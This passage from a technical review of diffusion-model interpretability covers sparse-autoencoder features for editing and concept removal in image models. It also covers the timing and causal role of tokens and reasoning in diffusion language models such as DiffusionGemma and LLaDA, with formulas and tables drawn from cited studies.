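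Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features at each stage. To control layout, they added an object's features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere, using ten objects such as a dog, a book and a car. To control style, they added a single feature associated with cartoons, beaches or paintings across the whole image, and tested each on 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as successful if it brought the image closer to the target according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

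| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the target style | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Overall visual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final style percentages. These follow its table.)

Chance performance on the layout test is 25%, so the early edits clearly worked and the final ones had no effect. Chen and colleagues found the same limit on repositioning objects using a different method, which makes this result more convincing. The result also fits the theory that a diffusion run settles coarse structure before detail.

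The style result is weaker because any increase in similarity counted as a success, so random changes might pass about half the time. The size of the increase is better evidence, and it was three times as large for edits made midway as for edits made at either end. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and final ones changed only small textures.

The stages weren't compared on entirely equal terms, however. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features by looking at images that activated them at the middle step, then found the most closely matching features at the other stages. The final stage covered only 10 of the 50 steps, while the others covered 20 each. The strength setting for layout edits was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Early edits needed to be strong because some connections in the network bypass the edited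 layer. For the cartoon feature, the same pattern held over a wide range of strengths, and a similar check would strengthen the layout comparison.

### Following a feature through a run

When each step has its own dictionary, a feature at step 1 has no fixed counterpart at step 25. Researchers can match features by their labels, but they can't be sure that the matched features represent the same concept.

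The simplest alternative is to train one autoencoder on activations from every step. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) did this for one layer at a time in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to remove unwanted content. To find the features for a concept, they calculated each feature's share of all feature activity in images with the concept, then subtracted its share in images without it. For example, a feature with 4% of the activity in butterfly images and 0.1% in others would score 0.039. On average, they needed only about two features per object.

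The removal test used a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. After a style was removed, the benchmark's classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of the images that should have had it. The classifier still recognised other styles 98.7% of the time and objects 98.1% of the time. Objects were harder to remove cleanly. Removal succeeded in 84.2% of cases, but the classifier then recognised the remaining objects only 90.1% of the time and styles 76.8% of the time.

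A shared dictionary has to handle activations whose typical values change as the noise falls. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale the activations before encoding them, using

x · (1 + scale) + shift

where the scale and shift depend on the step. On new images, this reduced the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations from 0.935 to 0.944. These are small gains. The researchers also used the features to remove ornate decoration from a building and to make a boy look older, but they showed these edits only as examples.

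Another difficulty is that much of the activation at one step simply carries over from the previous one. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, fit a linear prediction of each activation from the one before and keep only the remainder:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here, aᵢ is the activation at the *i*th recorded step. One autoencoder then learns from the whole sequence, which consists of the first activation and five remainders. Something that enters the image at one step and stays there appears once in this sequence instead of at every later step.

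One experiment switched the prompt partway through a run, for instance from a cat to a tiger, to test whether the features showed when the change happened. The switch came at one of four known times, and a classifier had to identify the time from the difference between the features of the switched and original runs. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance of activations explained |
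|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, on remainders | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| Whole run, on remainders | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| Whole run, on ordinary activations | 31% | 33% | 58% |

The separate dictionaries did best partly because each of their features belongs to a single step, so the list of changed features also identifies the time. With only five features, that advantage nearly disappeared. The whole-run dictionary on remainders also lets a researcher follow one feature from start to finish. In a diffusion transformer, the researchers switched the type of object at one of three times. With five features, the whole-run dictionary identified the correct time in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for a time-aware dictionary like the one in *TIDE*.

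Lei and Yao trained one dictionary for four layers and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0, a larger model. A small adapter for each layer converts its activations into a common form. The dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for a set of separate dictionaries. But the separate dictionaries came from work on a one-step model and were run in that setting, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

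The common dictionary lets researchers track a concept through the network. As a run continued, activity related to a concept generally shifted from the earliest of the four layers to later ones. The features involved also changed. In the earliest layer, the overlap between a concept's current top five features and its initial five fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

Lei and Yao also removed concepts. Of 139 images that had set off a nudity detector, only one still did after the removal, because of a bare foot. Erasing a horse could produce a person with a similar outline, and erasing a green truck left green in the background. The horse example suggests that the network can keep an object's rough shape and position while changing what the object is.

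### What accurate features can leave unexplained

Tinaz and colleagues could predict an image's layout best near the end of a run, when editing the layout features had no effect. A person reading those features at that stage would therefore learn where the objects are, but not what determined their positions. By then the noisy image already contains the layout, so the network may be able to recover it from there even if someone changes the features.

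A successful edit can show that a direction suppresses a concept without showing that the model relied on the original amount of that feature to produce it. Cywiński and Deja multiply a concept's features by a negative number instead of setting them to zero. Lei and Yao use a strength of 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts, so they can subtract several times what a feature originally contributed. Setting the feature to zero would test the model's reliance on it more directly, although the network might compensate through other features.

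Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt in their main test, which shows that the features record a change but not that they cause one. They also steered images with their features about as well as with other designs, but they say the causal role of individual features remains open.

Labels are also uncertain because people or other models choose them after seeing what activates a feature. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe features in the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1. They warn that the descriptions may pick up simple traits such as colour. A feature they labelled as anime style changed images for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", so the label described its effect too broadly. Tinaz and colleagues reduce this risk by testing their labels on new prompts.

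*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches a phrase such as "red dress" to features without using written labels. It finds the feature whose most active image patches best match the phrase, then adds that feature's direction to the dress area. In 1,000 test cases, the best dictionaries achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference method that used activations from an image of the desired result. But the same image-text model both selected the feature and scored the outcome, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring edit strength in each case. The result shows what a single feature can do under favourable conditions, and a person choosing one strength in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

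They also compared 150 autoencoders and found one that explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of the features in its dictionary. Shabalin and colleagues had a similar problem with FLUX.1, where autoencoders explained over 60% of the variance although more than 99% of their features were inactive. A few dozen directions held most of the variance in that model. If one direction accounts for 99% of the variance, a dictionary that reproduces only that direction will explain 99% of it, however much the other directions matter to the picture. Rescaling the activations so that every direction counted equally brought the share of inactive features below 30%.

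The prompt-switch experiment shows the same gap between reconstruction and explanation. The better each of the four dictionaries explained the activations, the worse it was at identifying when the prompt changed with all features available. A low reconstruction score is also a problem, because the missing part may contain something important. In the layer that Tinaz and colleagues edited, 20 active features explained between 57% and 63% of the variance, depending on the stage, which left around 40% not described by any feature.

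## When each part of the output is settled

Some parts of an output take their final form long before the last denoising step, as the layout of an image usually does. Researchers use three methods to determine when this happens, and the methods can give different results.

First acceptance is the first step at which the sampler accepts a token at a given position. Last change is the step after which the model's top prediction at that position stays the same. Both can be worked out from a recorded run. The rerun test instead involves adding noise to a finished output, running the sampler again and checking whether a feature comes back, such as the animal in a picture or the answer to a sum. The feature has settled by a given step if it nearly always comes back when the added noise matches that step's level.

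Suppose the sampler first accepts a token at step 4, when the top prediction is "cat", and the prediction changes to "dog" for good at step 7. First acceptance dates the token to step 4, and last change dates it to step 7. If adding back the noise of step 2 and rerunning the sampler always led to "dog", the rerun test would date it to step 2. In a left-to-right model, which never revises a token, first acceptance and last change always give the same step, but the rerun test can still give an earlier step.

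*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied masked models and found that such measures don't all follow the same schedule. Throughout denoising, simple probes recovered broad linguistic labels more easily than exact words. The final outcome depended most on a stretch of steps after the start. The study covers only three runs.

### The order in which DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

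Asaria and colleagues recorded first acceptance in 600 runs of DiffusionGemma, using six kinds of task with 20 prompts each and five random seeds per prompt. They summarised the order with a rank correlation called Kendall's τ_b, which compares every pair of tokens. A pair counts as concordant if the sampler accepted the left token first, discordant if it accepted the right token first, and tied if it accepted both in the same step. With *C* concordant, *D* discordant and *T* tied pairs out of *N*,

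τ_b = (C − D) / √(N(N − T))

A value of 1 means strict left-to-right order, 0 means no preference and −1 means strict right-to-left order.

For example, suppose the sampler accepts four tokens at steps 1, 1, 3 and 2, listed by position from left to right. Of the six pairs of tokens, four are concordant, one is discordant (the last two tokens) and one is tied (the first two), so τ_b is (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5), or 0.55.

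The measured values were close to this for five kinds of task, ranging from 0.43 to 0.60, but were about zero for JSON, a structured data format. An artificial process that accepts blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right would score 0.94 to 0.96 on four of the six tasks.

Ties explain much of the gap, as Asaria and colleagues acknowledge. DiffusionGemma accepted about 13 to 26 tokens per step on the longer tasks, and the order of tokens within a step is unknown. If a share *s* of pairs tie and all the others run left to right, the formula gives √(1 − s) instead of 1. The last two columns below apply this to the published figures, and are approximate because they use averages over 100 runs per task.

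| Task | τ_b | Tied pairs | Highest τ_b possible with those ties | Untied pairs in left-to-right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.51 | 28% | 0.85 | 80% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19% | 0.90 | 84% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 50% | 0.71 | 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% | 0.94 | 77% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 72% | 0.53 | 46% |

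Outside JSON, roughly four in five token pairs with a known order settled left to right. Code completion has the lowest τ_b of these five tasks mainly because so many of its tokens tie.

Grouping tokens makes the order look more regular. For the mathematics answers, Asaria and colleagues divided the text into bins and dated each bin by its first token to settle. As bin size increased from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, τ_b rose smoothly from 0.59 to 0.64, 0.70, 0.79 and 0.91. The rise shows nothing unusual at 16 tokens, although an earlier, smaller run had suggested that the model worked in blocks of that size. A canvas holds only four bins of 64, so the 0.91 is based on at most six pairs per canvas.

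The sampler also made 4,524 reversals, in which it rejected a position it had accepted earlier. The mean was 7.5 reversals per run but the median was 2, so a minority of runs account for most of them. The order was similar in the 220 runs with no reversals (0.58 compared with 0.51 for mathematics, and 0.39 compared with 0.43 for completing code). A position can lose its token while its top prediction stays the same, so some reversals may not reflect a changed prediction.

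Accepted tokens had an average entropy of 0.002 to 0.012 nats, depending on the task. The sampler's limit of 0.1 applies to the sum of their entropies, excluding the largest. If the sampler accepts 25 positions with equal entropies, each can have at most 0.0042. The low averages are therefore mostly a result of the limit, although Asaria and colleagues describe them as far inside it.

### Padding and pooled tasks

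All the figures above exclude the padding tokens that fill the rest of the canvas when an answer is shorter than it. The sampler accepts these tokens very early, and including them turned τ_b to about −0.9, which would suggest that the model writes backwards. Suppose a canvas has three words, accepted from left to right at steps 2, 3 and 4, followed by three padding tokens, all accepted at step 1. The three pairs of words are concordant, but all nine pairs of a word and a padding token are discordant, so τ_b is (3 − 9)/√(15 × 12), or about −0.45.

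Another error came from combining tasks. Asaria and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence when accepting tokens predicts a correct answer, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct run has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.75, and the third of runs with the lowest entropy were all correct, compared with 62% of the third with the highest. On factual questions, it was 0.47, which is consistent with chance.

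Combining all the tasks gave a score of 0.44, as if confidence were a slight sign of error. The tasks differ in both difficulty and typical entropy, so the combined score partly reflects differences between tasks. Early confidence during denoising can therefore be read as a sign of a correct answer in arithmetic, but not in factual recall.

### Length and structure before wording

The early padding also shows that DiffusionGemma estimates the length of its answer before it has chosen the words. Engels and colleagues calculate the estimate from the probability pᵢ that position *i* holds padding:

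expected length = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Each term is the chance that a position holds a real token, so the sum is the expected number of real tokens. If five positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0, or 2.5 tokens.

The model was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, it gave padding a probability near 100% at every position beyond about 55, while the words were still uncertain. The finished answer had 50 tokens. When the prompt requested other numbers of sentences, the model's length estimate was close to the final length after the first step and almost exact by the second. Predicting the length is fairly easy here because the prompt states how many sentences to write. A harder test would use questions where the length of the response depends on the answer itself, such as listing all the factors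 of a large number.

Code shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function that finds a particular stretch of a list, the function's name and the markers around the code block settled first, followed by the main loop. The variables the loop relies on and the comments settled last, although they appear earlier in the function. The researchers saw this "skeleton-first" order in many code prompts but didn't count how often it occurs.

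This is consistent with the acceptance figures, in which writing code had the strongest left-to-right bias. Engels and colleagues looked at when top predictions stopped changing, not first acceptance. A few lines that settle late would also have little effect on a correlation over every pair of tokens.

The August 2026 replication of the truncation experiments tested whether the order in which the model accepts tokens follows the logic of the task. It compared graduate-level science questions, which call for step-by-step reasoning, with poems, which have no obvious order, and with chains of reasoning that the model had to write in reverse. The researchers tracked the average position of the tokens accepted so far, with 0 at the left end of the text and 1 at the right. This average climbs from 0 to 0.5 in strict left-to-right writing and falls from 1 to 0.5 in strict right-to-left writing.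 The order followed each task's logical direction, but with a left-to-right bias that DiffusionGemma probably inherited from Gemma 4.

Training can change the order too. *TRIMS* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned masked models on 1,000 examples. Part of the training hid the easy tokens and left the hard ones visible, to teach the models to fill in hard tokens first. Tokens counted as harder the less probable they were under a left-to-right model. On grade-school mathematics, LLaDA then filled in 6.3 tokens per step, compared with 2.8 for a version without this training that used the same kind of sampler, with equal accuracy. However, training with easy tokens first or in random order also helped, and the study measured uncertainty during generation rather than the order itself. An order measured in one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

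### Answers that appear early

In masked models, which predict every blank at each step but keep only some of the predictions, the right answer often appears well before the last step. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded when LLaDA's top predictions first matched the correct answer to grade-school mathematics problems:

| Predictions the sampler keeps | Correct by 25% of the steps | Correct by 50% of the steps |
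|---|---|---|
| The most confident | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The most confident, with "Answer:" placed near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| A random selection | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The 97% in the paper's abstract is for random selection, which is a poor way to run the model. In a separate comparison with shorter outputs, the model solved 64% of the problems with random selection and 71% when the sampler kept the most confident predictions.

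The rows also differ in whether the model worked in blocks. With the confident sampler, it filled 256 positions in eight blocks, from left to right. Halfway through, the last four blocks were still blank, so the model had to predict an answer near the end across a long gap. With random selection, it worked on all 256 positions at once. The difference between 24% and 97% could therefore come from the blocks, the selection rule or both.

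Stopping early is a more direct test of whether the remaining steps matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues ended a run once the top prediction in the answer region was far enough ahead of the runner-up, then filled all the remaining blanks at once. LLaDA solved 77.9% of the problems in about 160 steps and 77.1% in the full 256. *Just on Time* (2026) applies the same idea to each token separately. These results show that later steps often add little to the answer, but they don't show whether the written working helped produce it.

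### Answers that appear and then vanish

The table of early answers includes only runs that ended with the right answer, so it can't show how often a model reaches the right answer and then changes it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured this for LLaDA in *Time Is a Feature*. In one run, the model predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but finished with 2 at step 64.

A basic masked model can't change a position once it is filled, but the answer's position may still be masked at step 55. If so, the 25 is only a prediction, and the model can still change it as it fills in the surrounding text.

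With outputs of 128 tokens, the results were:

| Benchmark | Correct at the last step | Correct at any step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 27.4% | 40.2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 20.3% | 28.1% |

With 512 tokens, the gap on GSM8K shrank from 12 points to 2, but on MATH500 it was still 11.

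The right-hand column can overstate what the model knew, because the model gets up to 64 attempts at each question, and one that kept changing its guess would sometimes reach the right number by luck. Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions from all steps in a weighted vote, with later steps counting more, but this raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 68.5% to 70.1%. Someone watching the steps would often see the right answer but would have trouble telling it from the wrong ones.

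Wang and colleagues measure how much a run's predicted answer varies across steps by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if the answer never changes. If 48 of 64 steps give the answer 25 and the other 16 give 2, and each step counts equally, it is 0.56 nats. Runs that ended correctly tended to have lower entropy.

The researchers then trained LLaDA to keep this entropy low, without giving it the correct answers. Its score on Countdown rose by 25 points on average, and its predictions became more consistent from step to step. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to make fewer changes in their predictions, even though a reader could use those changes to spot an unreliable answer.

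### Critical windows

The rerun test can show whether the output could still have turned out differently, which a record of one run can't. There is a mathematical theory of what results to expect from this test. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) defines a critical window as a short stretch of the denoising process during which a particular feature of the output is determined.

The simplest case has only two possible outputs, +1 and −1, which are equally likely. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a noisy value *x*. The chance that *x* came from +1 is

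P(+1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²))

For a noisy value of 1, this is 0.62 when σ is 2 and 0.9997 when σ is 0.5, so a value that is weak evidence at high noise becomes almost conclusive at low noise.

The rerun test starts from +1, adds noise and lets an ideal sampler remove it. Because the noise varies, so does *x*, and the chance of returning to +1 is the average of the formula over all the values that *x* could take:

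| Noise (σ) | Chance of +1 when x = 1 | Chance that a rerun returns to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |

A rerun at a noise level of 4 restores the original about half the time, and a rerun at 0.5 almost always does. The outcome is mostly settled between these two levels, although the noise falls gradually.

Real outputs fall into many overlapping groups. Suppose the original is a brown cat. With a little noise, the rerun gives another brown cat. With more noise it may give a cat of any colour, and with a great deal it may give any image at all. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove when the middle case occurs. The noise must be strong enough that brown cats look like cats in general, but weak enough that cats still look different from everything else. If both conditions hold to within a small error ε,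 the rerun's output differs from a random cat by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where *W* is the total probability of all other images divided by that of cats. The difference here is total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

If cats make up half of all images, *W* is 1, and an ε of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.085. If cats make up 1%, *W* is 99 and the limit is about 3.5, which doesn't constrain the distance because the distance can't exceed 1 anyway. For rare features, the two conditions have to hold much more exactly before the theorem is useful.

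Li and Chen also prove that when groups are nested, as brown cats are within cats, the sampler settles the broad feature before the narrow one. Their proof covers clusters with a bell-curve shape, while Li, Karan and Chen make no assumption about shape.

### Why a single digit can stay open

A masked-text example in *Blink of an eye* has only two possible texts, which differ at *d* positions. Noise masks each position with probability *t*. The sampler can tell which text it is restoring if at least one of the differing positions is visible, which has a probability of 1 − t^d. With ε set to 0.1, the paper's formulas give these windows:

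| Positions that differ | Share of text masked when the window opens | Share masked when it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 95.5% |

If the two texts differ in 100 places, the choice between them is settled almost as soon as the first words appear, but if they differ in only one digit, it can stay open until nearly the end. Real models can produce far more than two texts, and the written working may determine the digit sooner. Still, the example gives one reason a model could settle its topic and length early and change a numerical answer late.

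*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on 100 prompts, disturbing a text model early in a run changed the meaning of the output much more than disturbing it later, which mainly changed the wording.

DiffusionGemma doesn't fit the theory exactly, because each step also receives self-conditioning vectors, which adding noise to a finished text would not recreate. Engels and colleagues suggest, as future work, saving the tokens and vectors from a real run and restarting from there. This is a slightly different test, because it keeps whatever the saved state contained, whereas adding fresh noise can destroy some of it. Li and Chen therefore expect a feature to survive restarts from noisier points than it would in their own test.

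### The same test on left-to-right models

The theorem in *Blink of an eye* requires only that each stage of damage depends on the stage before it and nothing earlier. Deleting a text's tokens one at a time from the end meets this condition, so the test for a left-to-right model is to cut off the end of an answer and let the model write a new ending.

Li, Karan and Chen first tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with five fill-in-the-blank sentences, including one with a choice between a pirate and a ninja. The chance of getting the original choices back jumped exactly where the model had written each chosen word.

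They then took 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks, cut each answer off at a series of points, and had the model generate 100 new endings from each point. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between one cut and the next. On competition mathematics, these windows appeared in 42.2% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the remaining answers, the outcome became more certain gradually or was fairly predictable from the start.

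Answers with a critical window were also wrong more often. For Llama on competition mathematics, their accuracy was 41 percentage points lower. The mistake may occur in the window, or harder questions may produce both more windows and more errors.

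## Which parts of the output caused which

We can know when an answer settled without knowing what caused it to settle. When a model generates text left to right, later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. Within a DiffusionGemma canvas, any token may have influenced any other, regardless of their positions in the text or the steps at which the sampler accepted them.

### Why order doesn't identify a cause

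The difficulty follows from three features of DiffusionGemma's loop:

1. Attention runs both ways, so a word can depend on text to its right.
2. Acceptance is not final, so an early token can still change in response to text that appears at a later step.
3. The self-conditioning vectors carry guesses forward even from rejected positions, so a position can influence others before the sampler accepts a token there.

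Suppose a canvas begins with an answer and ends with its working, and the sampler accepts the answer at step 3 and the working at step 6. The answer may have shaped the working, but guesses about the working, carried in the vectors from step 2, may also have shaped the answer.

The order of the steps still rules out some causes, since nothing on the canvas after step 6 can have affected a prediction at step 4. But each step runs through many layers, and attention moves information between positions within them. The network could compute a sum at one position and use it at another within a single step, and both changes would appear in the same snapshot. Two changes can also have a common cause, such as the prompt, without either affecting the other.

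Timing is more informative in basic masked models. They never change a token after filling it, and they pass only tokens from one step to the next, so a token filled at step 20 cannot have affected one filled at step 10. But Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) warn in *Answer First, Reason Later* that the order in which tokens appear does not reveal the order of the network's internal computations. An answer that appears early might depend on reasoning that the network had already done internally but the sampler wrote out later.

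### An answer that changed from 9 to 8

In Engels and colleagues' square-number example, the order of events strongly suggests that DiffusionGemma's reasoning caused it to change its answer. By step 4, its leading answer for the number of squares between 400 and 800 was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in its reasoning, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

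Engels and colleagues call this self-correction. The endpoints' square roots are 20 and about 28.3, so 8 squares, those of 21 to 28, lie strictly between the endpoints. Including 400, which is also a square, gives 9. The first answer is therefore right on one reading of the question, and the case is better evidence that the model revised its answer than that it corrected a mistake. The working may only have changed whether the model included 400.

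The working may also have had no effect on the answer, because the network uses the prompt again at every step and could have recomputed the count from it. To test this, someone could put false working on the canvas, with 26.3 as the upper square root, and hold it there in both the tokens and the vectors. An answer of 6 would show that the model takes its count from the working, since only the squares of 21 to 26 would then qualify. An answer of 8 would suggest that the count came from another source.

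Engels and colleagues also saw runs in which the answer and the words around it settled before the reasoning did and did not change afterward. This "lock-in" was common when a new answer would have shifted the words after it, but it also occurred when no shift was necessary. The researchers suggest that the model can revise an answer only if its prediction of the answer stays uncertain until the reasoning has settled. They didn't measure how often lock-in happens. Timing alone would be a poor way to count it, because easy answers that were right from the start also settle early and never change.

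### A digit that disappears

The finished text in the square-number case still contains the working, but Engels and colleagues found another case in which part of the apparent working disappeared. They asked the model to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3.

Suppose the sequence starts with 5 and 8, and each new term is the sum of the previous two:

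| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 34 | 55 |
| Required text | 5 | 8 | 1Gold | 21 | 34 | 55 |

The 3 in 34 stays because it isn't the final digit. The two terms after 13 both depend on it (8 + 13 = 21 and 13 + 21 = 34), but the finished text must not contain 13. Engels and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a left-to-right model, can't do the task unless it writes out its reasoning first.

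DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3, kept it while the later terms settled, and then replaced it with "Gold". Engels and colleagues call this intermediate-context reasoning, because the model seems to use content that appears only in intermediate steps. In other runs, "Gold" remained the second or third candidate and never replaced the 3. They think this may be another form of lock-in.

They call the 3 causally necessary for the later terms, but they inferred this from the order of events. The network could instead have recomputed 13 from 5 and 8 whenever it needed it. Changing the 13 to 14 partway through, before the later terms had settled, would show whether the model reads the number from the canvas or recomputes it. If it reads the number, the next terms should become 22 and 36. If it recomputes the number, they should stay at 21 and 34. Another test would keep the 3 out of both the canvas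 and the vectors from the start, to see whether the model can still produce the later terms.

A reader of the finished sequence can recover the missing 13 by adding 5 and 8. In a longer argument, the reader might be unable to reconstruct a discarded intermediate result from the final text.

### What each method can establish

"What caused this?" can mean several things. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a diffusion model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One could ask which earlier states shaped an intermediate state, which denoising stage made the model choose "Paris" over another capital, or which words of the prompt led to "Paris". Each question needs a separate test that changes only the suspected causes, holds the chosen conditions fixed and measures the effect on the outcome in question.

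Mixing up these questions leads to mistakes. In a left-to-right model, Nguyen measured how much different parts of the text contributed to the next token. The model's earlier output accounted for 29% of the total and the user's question for 25%. The user's question also shaped that earlier output, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the question mattered less. The same mistake is easy to make with a canvas, where the best predictor of the answer at step 8 is usually the answer at step 7.

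The main methods establish different things:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the leading guesses at every step | Which change came first | Whether the earlier change affected the later one |
| Rerunning many times from a saved step | Whether the outcome was still open at that step | Which part of the saved state decided it |
| Removing, replacing or inserting tokens | Whether the answer responds to that content | Whether it responds to the meaning or to an unfamiliar canvas |
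| Copying activations from another run | Where and when the network holds information that can change the outcome | Whether other routes carry the same information |

Changing a token once in DiffusionGemma may have little effect, because the sampler can replace it at the next step. Researchers therefore have to hold the new token in place at every step, and they may have to change the vector as well. The letter and palindrome experiments changed the probabilities in the vectors directly and showed that lower-ranked candidates can affect the output.

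### Reasoning written after the answer

A left-to-right model can determine its answer before writing any reasoning, then write reasoning to match. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this by replacing the reasoning with ellipses or a misleading argument and checking whether the answer changes. A diffusion model can also write its answer on the canvas first and fill in the reasoning around it.

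The August 2026 replication of the truncation experiments ran such a test on DiffusionGemma. It used four groups of problems: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains of calculations followed by a transformation. The researchers replaced a share of the reasoning with random tokens and held them in place at every step. The baseline was runs with the model's own reasoning held in place. They measured how often the answer flipped and averaged the result over several shares. For example, flip rates of 10% with a quarter of the reasoning replaced and 50% with three quarters replaced would average to 30%.

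This flip rate rose with two other measures. One was difficulty, rated by three language models that saw only the problem and its correct answer. The other was the step after which the answer stopped changing, taken as the median of five runs. Harder problems tended to have answers that settled later and depended more on the reasoning. The answer usually became certain before the reasoning did when the flip rate was low, but stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled when it was high.

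This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed the reasoning and measured the effect. It suggests that DiffusionGemma writes some of its reasoning after reaching an answer, mainly on easy problems where it needs little help. But a low flip rate doesn't prove that the original reasoning had no effect, because the network may be able to recompute an easy answer when the reasoning is missing. A high flip rate may also occur because the model is less confident in its answers to hard problems, so any disturbance could flip them. Replacing an equally long passage of irrelevant text would show how much of the effect is specific to the reasoning.

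The link between difficulty and timing also appears in masked models. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA place its answer before its reasoning in the text, on arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty. In runs of 256 steps, it filled in the answer to X + Y + Z at step 10 on average, and the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W at step 203. When the model had to fill positions from left to right, the averages were steps 10 and 13. The long delay therefore came from the usual sampler, which first fills the positions where the model is most confident. Despite the delay, the model got only one answer right at the hardest level.

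Yu and colleagues also compared accuracy when the prompt asked for the answer before or after the reasoning. When the answer came first, Qwen, a left-to-right model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy, while LLaDA lost no more than 14%. LLaDA may have used its reasoning in both orders, or it may have needed little reasoning in either. Results from Yeom and colleagues favour the first explanation, at least on grade-school mathematics. In a sample of 247 problems, LLaDA solved 46% when told to give only the answer and 78% when allowed to write out its reasoning.

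### Holding back the answer

Masked models still often fix the answer before much of the reasoning. On competition mathematics with 512 positions, Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA fixed its answer before the median token of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses. On grade-school mathematics, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share from 15.9% to 24.5%.

To test whether the model's early commitment to an answer matters, researchers turned 640 grade-school problems into multiple-choice questions. They reserved one position in the output for the answer's letter and kept the model from filling it until about halfway through the run. As a control, they held back a single reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled at almost the same time as the answer.

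| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

These models pass only tokens from one step to the next, so the extra steps could help only through the text the model filled in during those steps. The gains are therefore good evidence that the reasoning influenced some of the delayed answers. For LLaDA-8B, the delay corrected 4.5% of all answers and made 1.2% wrong. It didn't change whether most answers were correct, which fits with the model needing its written reasoning on only some problems.

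Delaying the answer may help less in ordinary use. LLaDA-8B normally fixed its answer after 2% of the run when a position was reserved for it, but after 23% in the free-form competition problems, which leaves less to gain from a delay.

### Erasing and transplanting reasoning

Reasoning already on the canvas can also keep a model from changing its answer. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this by giving masked models new evidence partway through a run. They tested Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, a newer version of LLaDA, on 150 multiple-choice questions, with 32 denoising steps. At step 20 they wrote the relevant facts into a reserved part of the canvas. At step 24 they erased some of the model's text and let it fill the gaps.

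| Text erased at step 24 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Answer only | 55.6% |
| Answer and reasoning | 96.7% |

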